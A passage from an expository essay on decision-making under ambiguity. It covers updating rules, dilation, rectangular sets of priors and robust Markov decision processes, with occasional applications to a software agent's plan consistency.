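They guarantee less consistency than the extreme rules do. Kovach's agent satisfies *weak planning consistency*. If, in advance, it likes an uncertain option inside E with a sure amount outside E at least as much as the sure amount everywhere, then after E it does not prefer the sure amount to the option. The converse can fail, so the agent may come to prefer an option that it would not have committed to. For Cheng's agent, two options are guaranteed to be equally good after E only if they tied in advance under both of the earlier assumptions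 about the branch that did not occur, those behind full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating. In the urn, the agent ranks red and black in opposite ways under the two assumptions, so this guarantee does not apply.

An updating rule that lies between two others can produce a preference that neither of them produces. Kovach describes an urn of red, blue and yellow balls and a set of priors with three corners, (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.10, 0.30, 0.60). Kate learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. Full Bayesian updating puts the chance of red between 1/4 and 3/4, and maximum-likelihood updating puts it at exactly 1/2, so under either rule she is indifferent between equal bets on red and blue. Under the intermediate rule with a threshold of 1/2, she discards the priors near the third corner. The chance of red is then between 3/10 and 3/4, and she strictly prefers to bet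 on red.

Discarding priors also makes the order of the evidence matter. Suppose a fault has four possible causes, with probabilities

(1/4, 1/4 − β, 1/4 + 2β, 1/4 − β), for β between 0 and 1/8.

If a single test rules out causes 3 and 4, the maximum-likelihood agent concludes that β is 0 and that causes 1 and 2 are equally likely. If one test rules out cause 4 and a later one rules out cause 3, the agent concludes after the first test that β is 1/8, keeps that value, and ends up thinking cause 1 is twice as likely as cause 2. Kovach, who gives this example, calls this a *primacy effect* and shows that full Bayesian updating is the only case of the partial rule that is guaranteed to avoid it. An agent can also avoid it by keeping its original set of priors and judging every prior against all the evidence so far each time it updates, as Heyen's agent does.

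Hill's *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (2019) proposes a more general rule, under which the agent keeps the conditional beliefs it is most confident in and gives up only those it is less confident in. Full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating are special cases, and according to Kovach so is partial Bayesian updating. All of these rules satisfy consequentialism, so none can preserve both plans in the urn example. When the set of priors is rectangular, the full Bayesian, partial Bayesian and maximum-likelihood rules give the same result.

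The choice of rule also matters to anyone trying to influence the agent. Cheng studies a persuasion model in which a sender reports on some fact through one of several devices, without revealing which. In an example due to Beauchêne, Li and Li, the sender gains from this secrecy if the receiver uses full Bayesian updating. Cheng shows that the scheme becomes worse for the sender than the best unambiguous scheme as soon as the receiver's rule moves slightly towards maximum likelihood. The sender can still gain by choosing devices that all have the same overall probability of producing each signal. The receiver then has no reason to discard any of them, so its updating rule makes no difference.

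### An updating rule for ambiguity-neutral agents

Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, applies maximum likelihood to an agent that is not averse to ambiguity. The agent has a *benchmark prior*, its best guess, and a set of other priors that it cannot rule out. It uses only the benchmark to make choices. When it observes E, it narrows the set to the priors that gave E the highest probability. It then updates these priors on E and adopts the one closest to the updated benchmark as its new belief. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suleymanov presents this rule as the way to stay as dynamically consistent as possible while still learning from the observation.

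In the urn example, suppose the benchmark is 40 red balls. The agent is then indifferent between red and black in both problems, so it does not have Ellsberg preferences. After "not yellow" it moves to 50 red balls and prefers red, by 5/9 to 4/9. If a correct bet on black paid 1.1 in problem 1, the agent's preference would strictly reverse. It would plan to bet on black, by 0.37 to 0.33, and then switch to red after "not yellow", by 0.56 to 0.49. So an agent can be dynamically inconsistent without being ambiguity-averse, provided that it treats what it observes as evidence about which prior is right.

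The rule guarantees consistency when all the plausible priors assign the same probability to the observation. The agent then keeps its benchmark and applies Bayes' rule as usual. For other observations, the agent will generally be inconsistent.

### Dilation

Even a rule that uses likelihoods cannot favor one prior over another when every prior gave the observation the same probability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin X and, independently, a coin Y whose chance of heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent sees neither coin and learns only whether they match. The probability of a match is 1/2 for every value of q.

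P(match) = q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2

P(X is heads | match) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q

P(X is heads | no match) = ((1 − q)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − q

The chance that X is heads is exactly 1/2 before the answer, but could be anything from 0 to 1 after either answer. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), Seidenfeld and Wasserman call this *dilation*, which occurs when the bounds on an event's probability become strictly wider whichever of the possible observations arrives. They give conditions under which it happens and identify some sets of priors that are immune to it. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), Wasserman and Seidenfeld add that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

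The arithmetic is correct, though the result looks strange. If the coins match, X is heads exactly when Y is heads, so the agent's uncertainty about Y now applies to X too. If the agent had known that q was between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance that X is heads would have widened only to that range.

For a maxmin agent, dilation can cause a reversal after every possible observation. Suppose that after hearing the answer the agent can either take a sure 0.40 or bet on X, receiving 1 if it is heads. In advance, the best plan is to bet regardless of the answer, which guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2. The "match" branch contributes q/2 and the "no match" branch contributes (1 − q)/2, so the total is 1/2 for every q. Once the agent hears the answer, only one branch remains and the bet's worst-case expected payoff is 0, so the agent takes the 0.40 whichever answer it hears.

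Maximum-likelihood updating does not help. Every value of q gave "match" a probability of 1/2, so the rule keeps the whole set of priors. Kovach's rule also keeps the whole set at any threshold, as does Cheng's at any weight. Suleymanov's agent, with a benchmark in which Y is fair, would still put the chance of heads at 1/2. It avoids dilation because it acts on a single distribution.

A slight bias in X makes the maximum-likelihood agent go wrong in the other direction. Suppose X has a known 0.6 chance of landing heads. The probability of a match is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q is 1. Y then always lands heads, so a match means that X is heads. The probability that the coins differ is 0.6 − 0.2q, which is highest when q is 0. Y then always lands tails, so a mismatch also means that X is heads. The agent therefore becomes certain that X is heads whichever answer it hears, while a full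 Bayesian agent again ends up with the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1. If the sure alternative to the bet were 0.90, the maximum-likelihood agent would plan to take it, because the bet is worth only 0.60 before the answer, but after either answer it would turn down the 0.90 and bet.

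## When does rectangularity prevent the reversal, and what does it cost?

An agent can also avoid reversals by starting from a suitable set of priors, whatever rule it uses to update them. Epstein and Schneider identified exactly which sets are suitable for an agent that judges each option by its worst case and looks only forward. Their condition, *rectangularity*, removes the reversal from the urn example, but the agent must then plan as though it did not know how many black balls the urn holds.

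### What makes a set of priors rectangular

Any prior splits into two parts. One is a *one-step belief*, which gives the probabilities of the possible next observations. The other is a *conditional belief* for each of those observations, which gives the probabilities of everything else once it has arrived. In the urn, the one-step belief is the chance t of hearing "not yellow". The only conditional belief that matters is the chance b that the ball is black given "not yellow", since "yellow" leaves nothing open. Together they give back the prior:

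(black, red, yellow) = (t·b, t·(1 − b), 1 − t)

A set of priors is rectangular if the agent can take the one-step belief from any prior in the set, combine it with conditional beliefs from any other priors in the set, and always get a prior that is also in the set. For two possible observations E and F, this means that whenever m, p and p′ are in the set, so is

m(E) · p(· | E) + m(F) · p′(· | F).

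In a longer problem, the same condition applies at every point of the tree. Recombining a prior's own parts gives back the same prior, which is already in the set. Rectangularity therefore requires the set to be large enough to contain the combinations of parts from different priors as well.

The urn's set of priors is too small to be rectangular. With 30 red balls, the chance of "not yellow" (t) is 7/12 and the chance of black given "not yellow" (b) is 4/7. With 50 red balls, t is 3/4 and b is 4/9. Because b falls as t rises, the agent's priors form a curve between opposite corners of a rectangle on a graph of b against t. A rectangular set with the same ranges would fill the whole rectangle.

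### Epstein and Schneider's theorem

The theorem concerns an agent that moves through a finite tree of observations, which it knows in advance, and may receive a payoff at each date. It makes five assumptions:

- The agent satisfies consequentialism at every point in the tree.
- At every point in the tree, the agent's preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, so it uses maxmin expected utility.
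- The agent ranks lotteries with known odds in the same way at every point in the tree.
- If two plans pay the same up to now, and one is at least as good as the other after every possible next observation, it is at least as good now. This is dynamic consistency.
- The agent does not treat any event in the tree as impossible.

Epstein and Schneider prove that these assumptions hold if and only if the agent has a utility function u, a discount factor β and a closed, convex, rectangular set of priors, all giving every event positive probability, and values a plan f at date t by

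V_t(f) = min over p in C_t of E_p[u(f_t) + β·u(f_{t+1}) + β²·u(f_{t+2}) + …].

Here C_t is the set of priors after full Bayesian updating, which is thus a conclusion of the theorem. The same value also satisfies a recursive formula:

V_t(f) = u(f_t) + β · min over m of E_m[V_{t+1}(f)],

where m ranges over the one-step beliefs at that point. The agent can therefore use backward induction, as an expected-utility agent does.

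To see why, suppose there is one payoff, at the end, and no discounting. In a rectangular set, the agent's worst conditional belief after one observation is compatible with its worst conditional belief after any other, so

min over p of E_p[u(f)] = min over m of Σ m(o) · (min over p of E_p[u(f) | o]).

The weights m(o) are positive, so improving the worst case after any observation never lowers the total. The best choice at each branch is therefore part of a best plan.

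The converse, that dynamic consistency implies rectangularity, is less obvious. If the agent is dynamically consistent, a plan's value now depends on its future only through its values after the next observation, and never falls when one of those values rises. Epstein and Schneider show that this dependence must be a worst-case expectation over the agent's one-step beliefs. The agent therefore has the same advance preferences as one whose set of priors contains all the mixed combinations. A maxmin agent's preferences uniquely determine its closed, convex set of priors, so the two sets are equal and the original set is rectangular.

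A modeller can also build a rectangular set from scratch by choosing one-step beliefs at each point of the tree. Any choice is allowed, and each determines exactly one rectangular set.

Rectangularity also makes all the competing updating rules coincide, as Kovach notes. In a rectangular set, each conditional belief appears in some prior that gave the observation its highest probability, so a maximum-likelihood agent discards priors without losing any conditional beliefs.

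### The rectangular hull of the urn's priors

Every set of priors has a *rectangular hull*, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the urn's hull, t ranges from 7/12 to 3/4 and b ranges independently from 4/9 to 4/7.

The hull contains priors that fit no urn the agent thinks possible. One combines t = 7/12 from the urn with 30 red balls and b = 4/9 from the urn with 50, which gives black a probability of 7/27, or about 31 balls in 120. The opposite combination gives 3/7, or about 51 balls. The agent knows that exactly 40 are black. The probabilities of red and yellow each still range from 1/4 to 5/12.

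| Problem | Plan | Guaranteed value, original set | Guaranteed value, hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bet on black | 1/3 | 7/27 (0.259) |
| 1 | Bet on red | 1/4 | 1/4 (0.250) |
| 2 | Bet on black | 7/12 | 7/12 (0.583) |
| 2 | Bet on red | 2/3 | 4/7 (0.571) |

In problem 2, a bet on red loses only if the ball is black. The chance of that was exactly 1/3 under the original set, but it can be as high as 3/7 under the hull. The yellow payoff therefore loses most, but not all, of its value as a hedge. The bet is still worth more than the 1/2 it gets when the branches are scored separately, because no distribution in the hull makes both red and yellow rare.

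The agent now plans to bet on black in both problems, and after "not yellow" it does so. The reversal has gone.

However, the agent still behaves the same way after the announcement. The hull has the same conditional beliefs as the original set, so the agent makes the same bet as the full Bayesian agent that broke its plan. It gives up the plan for problem 2 in advance instead of abandoning it later, and by the original priors it loses the same 1/12 of guaranteed value. In the login incident, an engineer would see the agent plan to restore the configuration file and then restore it, where before it had planned to patch the bug. The agent's actions in the log now match its plan, but it is no more likely to resolve the incident.

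The hull also affects bets that involve no later choice. Before the draw, the agent values a bet on black at 7/27, so it would exchange the bet for a sure 0.30 even though the bet's expected value is 1/3. The agent treats the known chance of black as ambiguous only because it expects to hear whether the ball is yellow.

### When is the widening justified?

Epstein and Schneider do not recommend the hull for every problem. In one of their examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and the agent will learn whether the drawn ball is green. The agent's set of priors puts the chance of blue between 1/6 and 1/2. Under this set, a bet on blue or green is worth 2/3 in advance, and a bet on red or green is worth 1/2. Under the hull, the first falls to 4/9 and the second stays at 1/2, so the agent now prefers the second. They regard the original preference as intuitive and conclude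 that "in some settings, ambiguity may render dynamic consistency problematic".

They trace the problem to bets that the next observation only partly settles. One-step beliefs fully determine the agent's preferences among bets on the announcement itself, but hearing "not green" does not settle a bet on "red or green". If people have strong intuitions about such bets in advance, those intuitions can conflict with the preferences that backward induction produces.

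Their example of a setting where consistency is natural is the *ambiguous random walk*. A quantity starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each date. The agent thinks the chance of an upward step lies in some interval around one half, and the interval is the same whatever has happened so far. Suppose it runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent bets that the quantity will be back at zero after two steps. If a single unknown probability p governed both steps, the bet would win with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least 0.48. In the rectangular set, the chance of an upward step can be different after a rise and after a fall, so the guaranteed value is 0.40. The agent knows nothing that ties the two steps together, so using the rectangular set discards no information. It would discard information if the agent knew that both steps were tosses of the same coin.

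Many models fall between these cases. For instance, a modeller may allow every distribution within some distance of a reference model, as Hansen and Sargent do in their work on robust control, and such a set is generally not rectangular. Epstein and Schneider reply that an agent need not choose using the same set of models it considers possible. It can use the hull of that set, which is the smallest enlargement that makes backward induction work. They know of no intuitive choice that using the hull would contradict, but say they cannot prove there is none.

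A more positive defence comes from Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*. They treat each prior as an expert on a panel that advises a government. If every expert prefers one policy, the government adopts it. If they disagree, it judges each policy by its most pessimistic expert. When the government expects a report before it has to act, this procedure can lead to a choice that it regrets after the report, so the three authors add experts to the panel, subject to these conditions:

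- The enlarged panel agrees with the old one about how likely each report is.
- It agrees with the old one about every policy once a report has arrived.
- It never unanimously prefers a policy that the old panel did not unanimously prefer. They call this *Prudence*.

The rectangular hull is the largest panel that meets these conditions. Each new expert combines one old expert's probabilities for the reports with another's judgment after each report. On this view, the hull is a cautious reassessment by an agent that has considered what it will learn.

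Their example shows how far the reassessment can go. The experts agree that the climate has a 1/3 chance of being weakly sensitive to carbon dioxide, but they know nothing about how the other 2/3 divides between medium and high sensitivity. Policy A succeeds if sensitivity is low, and policy B succeeds if it is medium or high. Every expert prefers B, which has a 2/3 chance of success against 1/3 for A. Now suppose a report will reveal whether sensitivity is high. One of the original experts is sure that it is not. Another thinks that medium sensitivity is impossible, and so would be sure of low sensitivity after a report of "not high". The hull combines the first expert's belief about the report with the second's belief after it, which creates a new expert who is certain that sensitivity is low. The worst-case chance of success drops to 0 for B and 1/9 for A, so the government chooses A.

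Bastianello and colleagues accept this result and describe the preference as reversed "in a way that reflects the increase in ambiguity". Prudence stops the new panel from being unanimous where the old one was not, but it does not prevent the reversal, because the government can still choose against the old panel's unanimous advice. Bastianello and colleagues also quote the opposing view of Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who think dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect.

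*Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) raises the same difficulty with a four-colour urn. The urn holds equal numbers of red and yellow balls, and equal numbers of blue and pink, but the agent does not know how the total divides between the two pairs. A bet on "blue or yellow" wins with probability 1/2. Before the bet is settled, the agent will learn whether the ball is in the group "red or blue" or the group "yellow or pink". After either announcement, the bet could win with any probability from 0 to 1, so a maxmin agent values it at 0 and prefers a sure 1/2. The hull lets the red–blue split vary independently of the yellow–pink split, so the agent also values the bet at 0 before the announcement. Similarly, in the two-coin example of dilation, a bet on a fair coin is worth 0 under the hull to an agent that will learn whether the coin matches another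 of unknown bias.

Ceron and Vergopoulos defend this as a necessary drawback of acknowledging the ambiguity that the agent will face after the announcement. Their agent need not follow the evidence in every comparison. When one option is better than another under every prior that the evidence supports, the agent has to prefer it in advance only if the next announcement will fully resolve the uncertainty about both options, or if the option would still be better under every updated prior after any possible announcement. The agent chooses using the rectangular hull of the set of priors that its evidence supports.

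These defences are reasonable when an agent's uncertainty about what it will observe next is separate from its uncertainty about what will follow. They are much weaker when the agent knows a fact that links the two, such as that there are 40 black balls. The agent then acts on priors it knows to be false, just so that its plan matches a later choice that the hull does not change.

### Dependence on the information structure

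A set of priors is rectangular only relative to a particular information structure. The urn's original set is not rectangular when the announcement is "yellow" or "not yellow", but it is when the announcement is "black" or "not black". The chance of black is 1/3 under every prior, so combining it with any prior's split between red and yellow gives a prior in the set.

The hull that the agent builds for the yellow announcement is not rectangular for the black one. Epstein and Schneider point out the same problem for their urn. If the agent widens the set again to fix this, the range for the number of yellow balls grows from 30–50 to about 26–56, and the set is no longer rectangular for the yellow announcement. A set that is rectangular for yellow has limits on the chance of yellow and on the ratio of black to red, while one that is rectangular for black has limits on the chance of black and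 on the ratio of red to yellow. None of these limits can replace another, so if the agent keeps alternating between the two announcements, the set widens until it includes every distribution that gives all three colours some probability. The guaranteed value of a bet on any single colour is then 0.

This is awkward for an AI agent that selects its own tools. In the login incident, checking whether the provider is up corresponds to the yellow announcement, and comparing the configuration file with its last working version corresponds to the black one. If the agent can call either tool and holds the same priors whichever it calls, no useful set of priors is rectangular for both. Hill would let the agent's priors depend on the information it has chosen to receive, which also bears on whether such an agent would refuse information.

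A tool with open-ended output causes a further problem, because the theorem assumes that the agent knows the tree of possible observations in advance, and a search through log files can return almost any text. The agent could sort the results into a few classes, such as "points to the file", "points to the provider" and "neither", and make its priors rectangular for those. This would protect it only if it chose the classes before the search and sorted the text into them in the same way afterwards. The papers on rectangularity discuss investors, governments and bettors, so the application to software agents is an inference from the theorem's assumptions.

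Al-Najjar and Weinstein had objected more generally, in a passage that Ceron and Vergopoulos quote, that a theory of updating should still apply after "slight perturbations to the information structure", not only where it gives the desired results. Economists who use rectangular sets usually fix the information structure at the start, which is reasonable if, say, a firm publishes its earnings on known dates.

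### Hill's argument about expected observations

Hill uses this dependence to defend ambiguity aversion. He judges consistency by the observations that the agent itself expects. If the agent expects exactly the theorist's announcements, consistency requires its set of priors to be rectangular. So if an agent is consistent in Hill's sense but its set of priors is not rectangular, it must expect different observations.

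In Hill's example of an investor in a drug company, the drug has a 1/3 chance of performing regularly, and nobody knows how the other 2/3 divides between good and bad. One investment pays 1 if performance is regular or bad, and the other pays 1 if it is good or bad. The investor thinks the company will report nothing with probability 2/3, "bad" with a probability between 1/12 and 1/6, and "not bad" otherwise.

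| Report | Guaranteed value, "regular or bad" | Guaranteed value, "good or bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| "Not bad" | 1/3 | 0 |
| "Bad" | 1 | 1 |
| In advance | 0.39 | 0.53 |

If she must pick one investment for all three reports, she picks "good or bad". If neither investment paid anything for bad performance, she would prefer to bet on regular, so she makes Ellsberg's choices. Her best full plan, worth 0.61, is to choose "good or bad" if the company reports nothing and "regular or bad" if it reports "not bad", and she follows it whatever the company reports.

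To apply the same approach to the login incident, suppose the provider check times out with a known probability s, whatever the cause of the incident, and the agent learns nothing from a timeout. In problem 2, patching the bug after every result is worth (2/3)s + (4/7)(1 − s) and restoring the file after every result is worth 7/12, so patching is better if s is more than 1/8. In problem 1, restoring is better for any s. An agent that expects the check to time out more than one time in eight can therefore make Ellsberg's choices in advance and still restore the file whenever it learns that the provider is up, without being inconsistent in Hill's sense.

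Hill's argument thus works when silence or a timeout is likely enough. When s is 0, the agent is back to using the rectangular hull. His approach also does not recover the guaranteed value the agent loses. In problem 2, patching after every result guarantees 2/3 under the original priors. The plan to patch after a timeout and restore otherwise guarantees (1 − s)/12 less.

Hill's approach also makes inconsistency harder to detect, since an analyst can explain away almost any reversal by supposing that the agent expected some other observation. He partly answers this by showing how, in principle, to infer an agent's expectations from its choices. Before the agent learns anything, the analyst asks which options it wants to keep available for later. The agent will keep any option that would be best after at least one observation it expects. Hill offers this as a theoretical foundation and leaves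 practical measurement to later work. A tester could also tell an agent exactly which results a tool can return. If the agent understands this and still reverses its plan, the tester cannot attribute the reversal to the agent expecting other results.

Hill's condition is also limited because it concerns the preferences the agent expects to have, which may differ from the ones it later has. An agent that wrongly expects to keep preferring the patch could satisfy the condition when it plans and still restore the file.

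### Beyond maxmin expected utility

Agents that don't judge by the worst case can also reverse their preferences. In the *smooth ambiguity model*, an agent puts weights on its priors and averages a concave function φ of the expected utility under each one. The curvature of φ measures the agent's aversion to ambiguity. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, give an example with Ellsberg's three colours, in which red has probability 1/3, every split between blue and yellow is equally likely, and φ(x) = ln(1 + x). In advance, the agent prefers 100 dollars on blue or yellow to 100 dollars on red or yellow, by 4.21 to 4.17. After it learns that the ball is not yellow and updates each prior by Bayes' rule, without changing the weights, it prefers the bet on red, by 3.98 to 3.69.

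Savochkin and colleagues looked for a counterpart to rectangularity in this model and found that it applies in fewer cases. Suppose an announcement splits the possibilities into two events, each with at least two possible states. Under some smoothness conditions, consistency and consequentialism can hold together only if there is no ambiguity about which event will occur, there is none about what follows within each event, or φ is exponential and the agent's beliefs satisfy an additional condition. An exponential φ gives the agent *constant absolute ambiguity aversion*, which means that its aversion to ambiguity stays the same when its utility rises by the same amount in every state.

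The same property appears in a more general result by Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*. They do not assume any particular way of handling ambiguity. They assume that the agent prefers a plan that is better in every state, and that its preferences are recursive, which means that they are dynamically consistent, do not depend on past consumption and do not change merely because time passes. They prove that such an agent must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. If it also likes to hedge, in the sense of Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, it must have *variational preferences*. Such an agent values a plan f by

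min over p of (E_p[u(f)] + c(p)),

where the cost c(p) is higher for priors that the agent finds less plausible. Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which the cost is zero inside the set of priors and infinite outside it.

Their condition for consistency, *generalized rectangularity*, replaces a property of sets with an equation between two ways of valuing plans. Let I₀ give the value of a whole uncertain future in advance, and let I₁ give the value of uncertainty about the next observation alone. Write X for total discounted utility from the next date onward, and X_s for that total once the agent has observed s. The equation is

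I₀(X) = β · I₁(s ↦ I₀(X_s)/β),

where s ↦ I₀(X_s)/β is the payoff that depends only on the next observation. The agent must get the same value whether it judges the whole future at once or first values what would follow each observation. If both I₀ and I₁ are ordinary expectations, this is the law of iterated expectations. In this basic version the agent's beliefs never change, as though it drew from a new Ellsberg urn at every date. When the agent can learn, it has to satisfy one such equation for every possible history.

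Marinacci and colleagues suggest using the equation as an experimental test. A researcher would estimate the utility function, the discount factor and I₀ from a person's advance choices, then check whether any I₁ solves the equation. If one does, the estimated preferences are dynamically consistent. The test requires no data on choices the person makes after an observation.

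## What changes over long trajectories, as modelled by robust Markov decision processes?

The urn example has one announcement and one choice. An agent that makes hundreds of choices faces so many possible histories that nobody could list its priors over them or compare its plans one by one. Operations researchers and computer scientists use a more compact description, in which the agent usually needs to know only its current state. This makes long problems solvable, but the modeller must also decide whether the unknown odds stay the same from one step to the next, a question that didn't arise with the urn.

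### The model

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and a *transition kernel*, a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. How the agent reached its current state does not affect what happens next. A *policy* is a plan for choosing actions. A *stationary* policy chooses actions the same way on every visit to a state, while a *history-dependent* policy can use everything the agent has seen. The usual objective is the expected *discounted return*, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

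In a *robust Markov decision process* the agent knows only that the kernel belongs to some set. Once the agent fixes its policy, each kernel determines one probability distribution over everything that may happen, so a set of kernels is a set of priors. The agent maximises its guaranteed value:

max over policies π of (min over kernels P in the set of R(π, P)),

where R(π, P) is the expected discounted return. It is common to picture the minimum as the move of an imaginary opponent, *nature*, who sees the policy and picks the worst kernel. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, traces the model back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The set often comes from data. The modeller estimates the kernel from past transitions and admits every kernel within some distance of the estimate. If a set built this way has a 95 per cent chance of containing the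 true kernel, the policy has at least a 95 per cent chance of earning its guaranteed value or more in expectation.

With a known kernel, an agent can solve the problem by giving each state s a value v(s), the best expected return from that state on. The *robust Bellman equation* does the same for a set of kernels:

v(s) = max over π(s) of min over P(s) of Σ_a π(s,a) Σ_s′ P(s,a,s′) · [r(s,a,s′) + γ·v(s′)].

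Here π(s) gives the probability of each action in state s, P(s) gives the transition probabilities out of s, and r is the reward. Nature picks its worst probabilities separately in every state, which makes sense only if the set contains every combination of these choices. Such a set is called *s-rectangular*, and in it nature can combine the probabilities out of one state from one kernel with those out of another state from a different kernel. In an *sa-rectangular* set, nature can also choose separately for each action. Both conditions play the same role for states as Epstein and Schneider's condition does for the points of a decision tree.

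Grand-Clément shows that if the set is s-rectangular, convex and compact (closed and bounded), the solution of the equation is the guaranteed value from every state. A single stationary policy is then optimal from every starting state. This policy may have to randomise, because nature chooses the transition probabilities for all actions together, so the agent can hedge between actions. In one example, the optimal policy takes an action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. If the set is sa-rectangular, some policy that never randomises is optimal, and the set need not be convex.

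A policy is *uniformly optimal* if it is best from every starting state. Grand-Clément compares this property to subgame perfection, which also requires players to play well in parts of the game they don't expect to reach. An agent with such a policy can solve its problem again in any state, using the same set of kernels, and find no reason to deviate.

### One unknown parameter in two states

Without s-rectangularity, the agent may have a reason to change its plan partway through. Grand-Clément's notes give an example with two possible starting states and a single unknown parameter p between 0 and 1. We can think of p as the chance of rain and the starting states as two towns. A trader will be sent to one of the towns, with equal probability, and will work there for a day.

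- In town s0, the trader can open a stall, which earns 1 if the day is dry and nothing if it rains. The only alternative costs 1 for certain, so the trader opens the stall.
- In town s1, the trader can stay at home and earn 0, or sell umbrellas, which earns 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't.

The chance of rain is the same in both towns. Before learning the town, the trader has to settle what to do in s1.

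| Choice in s1 | Guaranteed value before the town is known | Guaranteed value once the trader is in s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between the two | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Sell umbrellas | 0 | −1 |

The best plan is to toss the coin. On average, the stall earns 1 − p and the coin toss earns p − 1/2, where p is the chance of rain. Each town has probability 1/2, so the plan is worth (1/2)(1 − p + p − 1/2) = 1/4 for any p, because a lower chance of rain raises the stall's average earnings by as much as it lowers the coin toss's.

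Then the trader arrives in s1 and solves the problem again. The stall is no longer possible, and the worst case for selling umbrellas is a day that is certain to be dry, so the trader stays at home. Evaluated before the journey, this policy has a guaranteed value of 0 instead of 1/4, because its worst case is certain rain, when the stall earns nothing and the trader sells no umbrellas.

The trader loses a hedge, as in the urn example, with the stall corresponding to the yellow payoff. Full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating both keep the whole set, because the chance of going to s1 was the same for every value of p, so arriving there is no evidence about the weather. Making the set s-rectangular would let the chance of rain differ between the towns. The coin toss would then be worth −1/4 in advance, so the trader would plan to stay at home from the start. This removes the reversal,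 but the trader still ends up with 0.

Grand-Clément uses the example to prove that a uniformly optimal policy may not exist, even among history-dependent policies. The discount factor is 0, so only one decision counts. The problem therefore doesn't require a long trajectory, though longer trajectories give it more chances to arise. If the trader starts at a depot and a coin toss after the first step decides the town, the same reversal happens one step into the journey.

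The random start matters because an agent that knows its starting state when it plans can prepare the best history-dependent policy for each possible start and use the one that applies. Grand-Clément shows that the resulting policy is optimal from every known start. It can still be suboptimal when the start is uncertain, as it is for the trader, whose separate plans are to open the stall from s0 and to stay at home from s1.

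### Rectangularity is necessary, for all rewards at once

Grand-Clément proves that no weaker condition lets the agent solve its problem one state at a time for every possible reward function. The theorems are about a compact set of kernels and its *convex hull*, which contains every mixture of those kernels.

- The robust Bellman equation gives the guaranteed value over the convex hull for every reward function, discount factor and starting distribution if and only if the convex hull is s-rectangular.
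- If the set is convex and there are at least two states and two actions, a uniformly optimal policy exists for every reward function and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular.
- A uniformly optimal policy that never randomises exists for every reward function and discount factor if and only if the convex hull is sa-rectangular.

The idea behind the first theorem is that the equation adds up the worst cases of the separate states, which is correct only if a single kernel is worst in all of them at once. For the trader, the worst weather is certain rain in s0 and certain sun in s1, and no single p gives both. The proofs of necessity all set the discount factor to 0, so the condition is necessary even for decisions that look only one step ahead.

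"Every reward function" includes rewards that depend on the next state, as the trader's earnings depend on the weather. Grand-Clément points out that some sets that are not rectangular still behave well if rewards depend only on the current state and action. But the trader still changes plan under this restriction. If each combination of town, choice and weather leads to its own end state, which pays the trader's earnings one step later, then rewards depend only on the current state, and the only change to the table is that every figure is multiplied by γ.

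The theorems show that a set without the property will fail for some rewards, but a particular task may have other rewards. A modeller who knows the task can check it directly, though the check may take a lot of computation. Deciding whether one fixed policy's guaranteed value is below some number can be *NP-hard*, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe there is none. The proof in Grand-Clément's notes, adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues, uses a process with only one action. The agent earns 1 whenever it is in its starting state, and nature tries to keep it away for as long as possible while moving only along the links of a given network. Under the constraints on the kernel, the best nature can do is a round trip that visits every state once, and finding out whether a network has such a trip is NP-hard. With an s-rectangular set, evaluating a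 stationary policy is much easier, because nature's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

### Rectangularity across states and over time

An s-rectangular set lets nature choose transition probabilities independently across states, but it does not determine whether those probabilities can differ between visits to the same state. In the basic model, nature chooses a kernel once, before the agent starts, and keeps it for the whole trajectory. Epstein and Schneider's condition applies to each point in the tree of observations, so it would let the probabilities differ at each of the ten points where a state visited ten times appears. The two kinds of rectangularity coincide if only one history leads to each state, because each state then appears at a single point of the tree.

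Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much this can matter. In state s0 the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and from either state the agent returns to s0. The agent does not know which action leads to which state, so the uncertainty set contains exactly two kernels, one for each possibility.

If nature has chosen once and for all, the agent can toss a coin on its first move and see where it ends up. From then on it repeats the action if the result was good and switches if it was bad. It earns the first reward with probability 1/2 and every later one for certain, so its guaranteed value is

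γ · (1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)),

or about 4.29 with a discount factor of 0.9. No policy can guarantee more, because any first action is wrong under one of the two kernels. The best stationary policy tosses a coin on every visit, which guarantees

(1/2) · γ/(1 − γ²),

or about 2.37. The agent also gets 2.37, and no more, if nature can choose again on every visit, since what the agent saw last time then says nothing about this time.

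| What nature may do | Guaranteed value, γ = 0.9 | Guaranteed value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of the two kernels once | 4.29 | 49.25 |
| Choose again at each visit, before the agent acts | 2.37 | 24.87 |
| Choose again at each visit, after the agent acts | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing: the agent knows the kernel | 4.74 | 49.75 |

Learning multiplies the guaranteed value by 1 + γ², so it nearly doubles that value when the agent cares about the distant future. Not knowing the kernel loses the agent about half of one reward, however long the trajectory.

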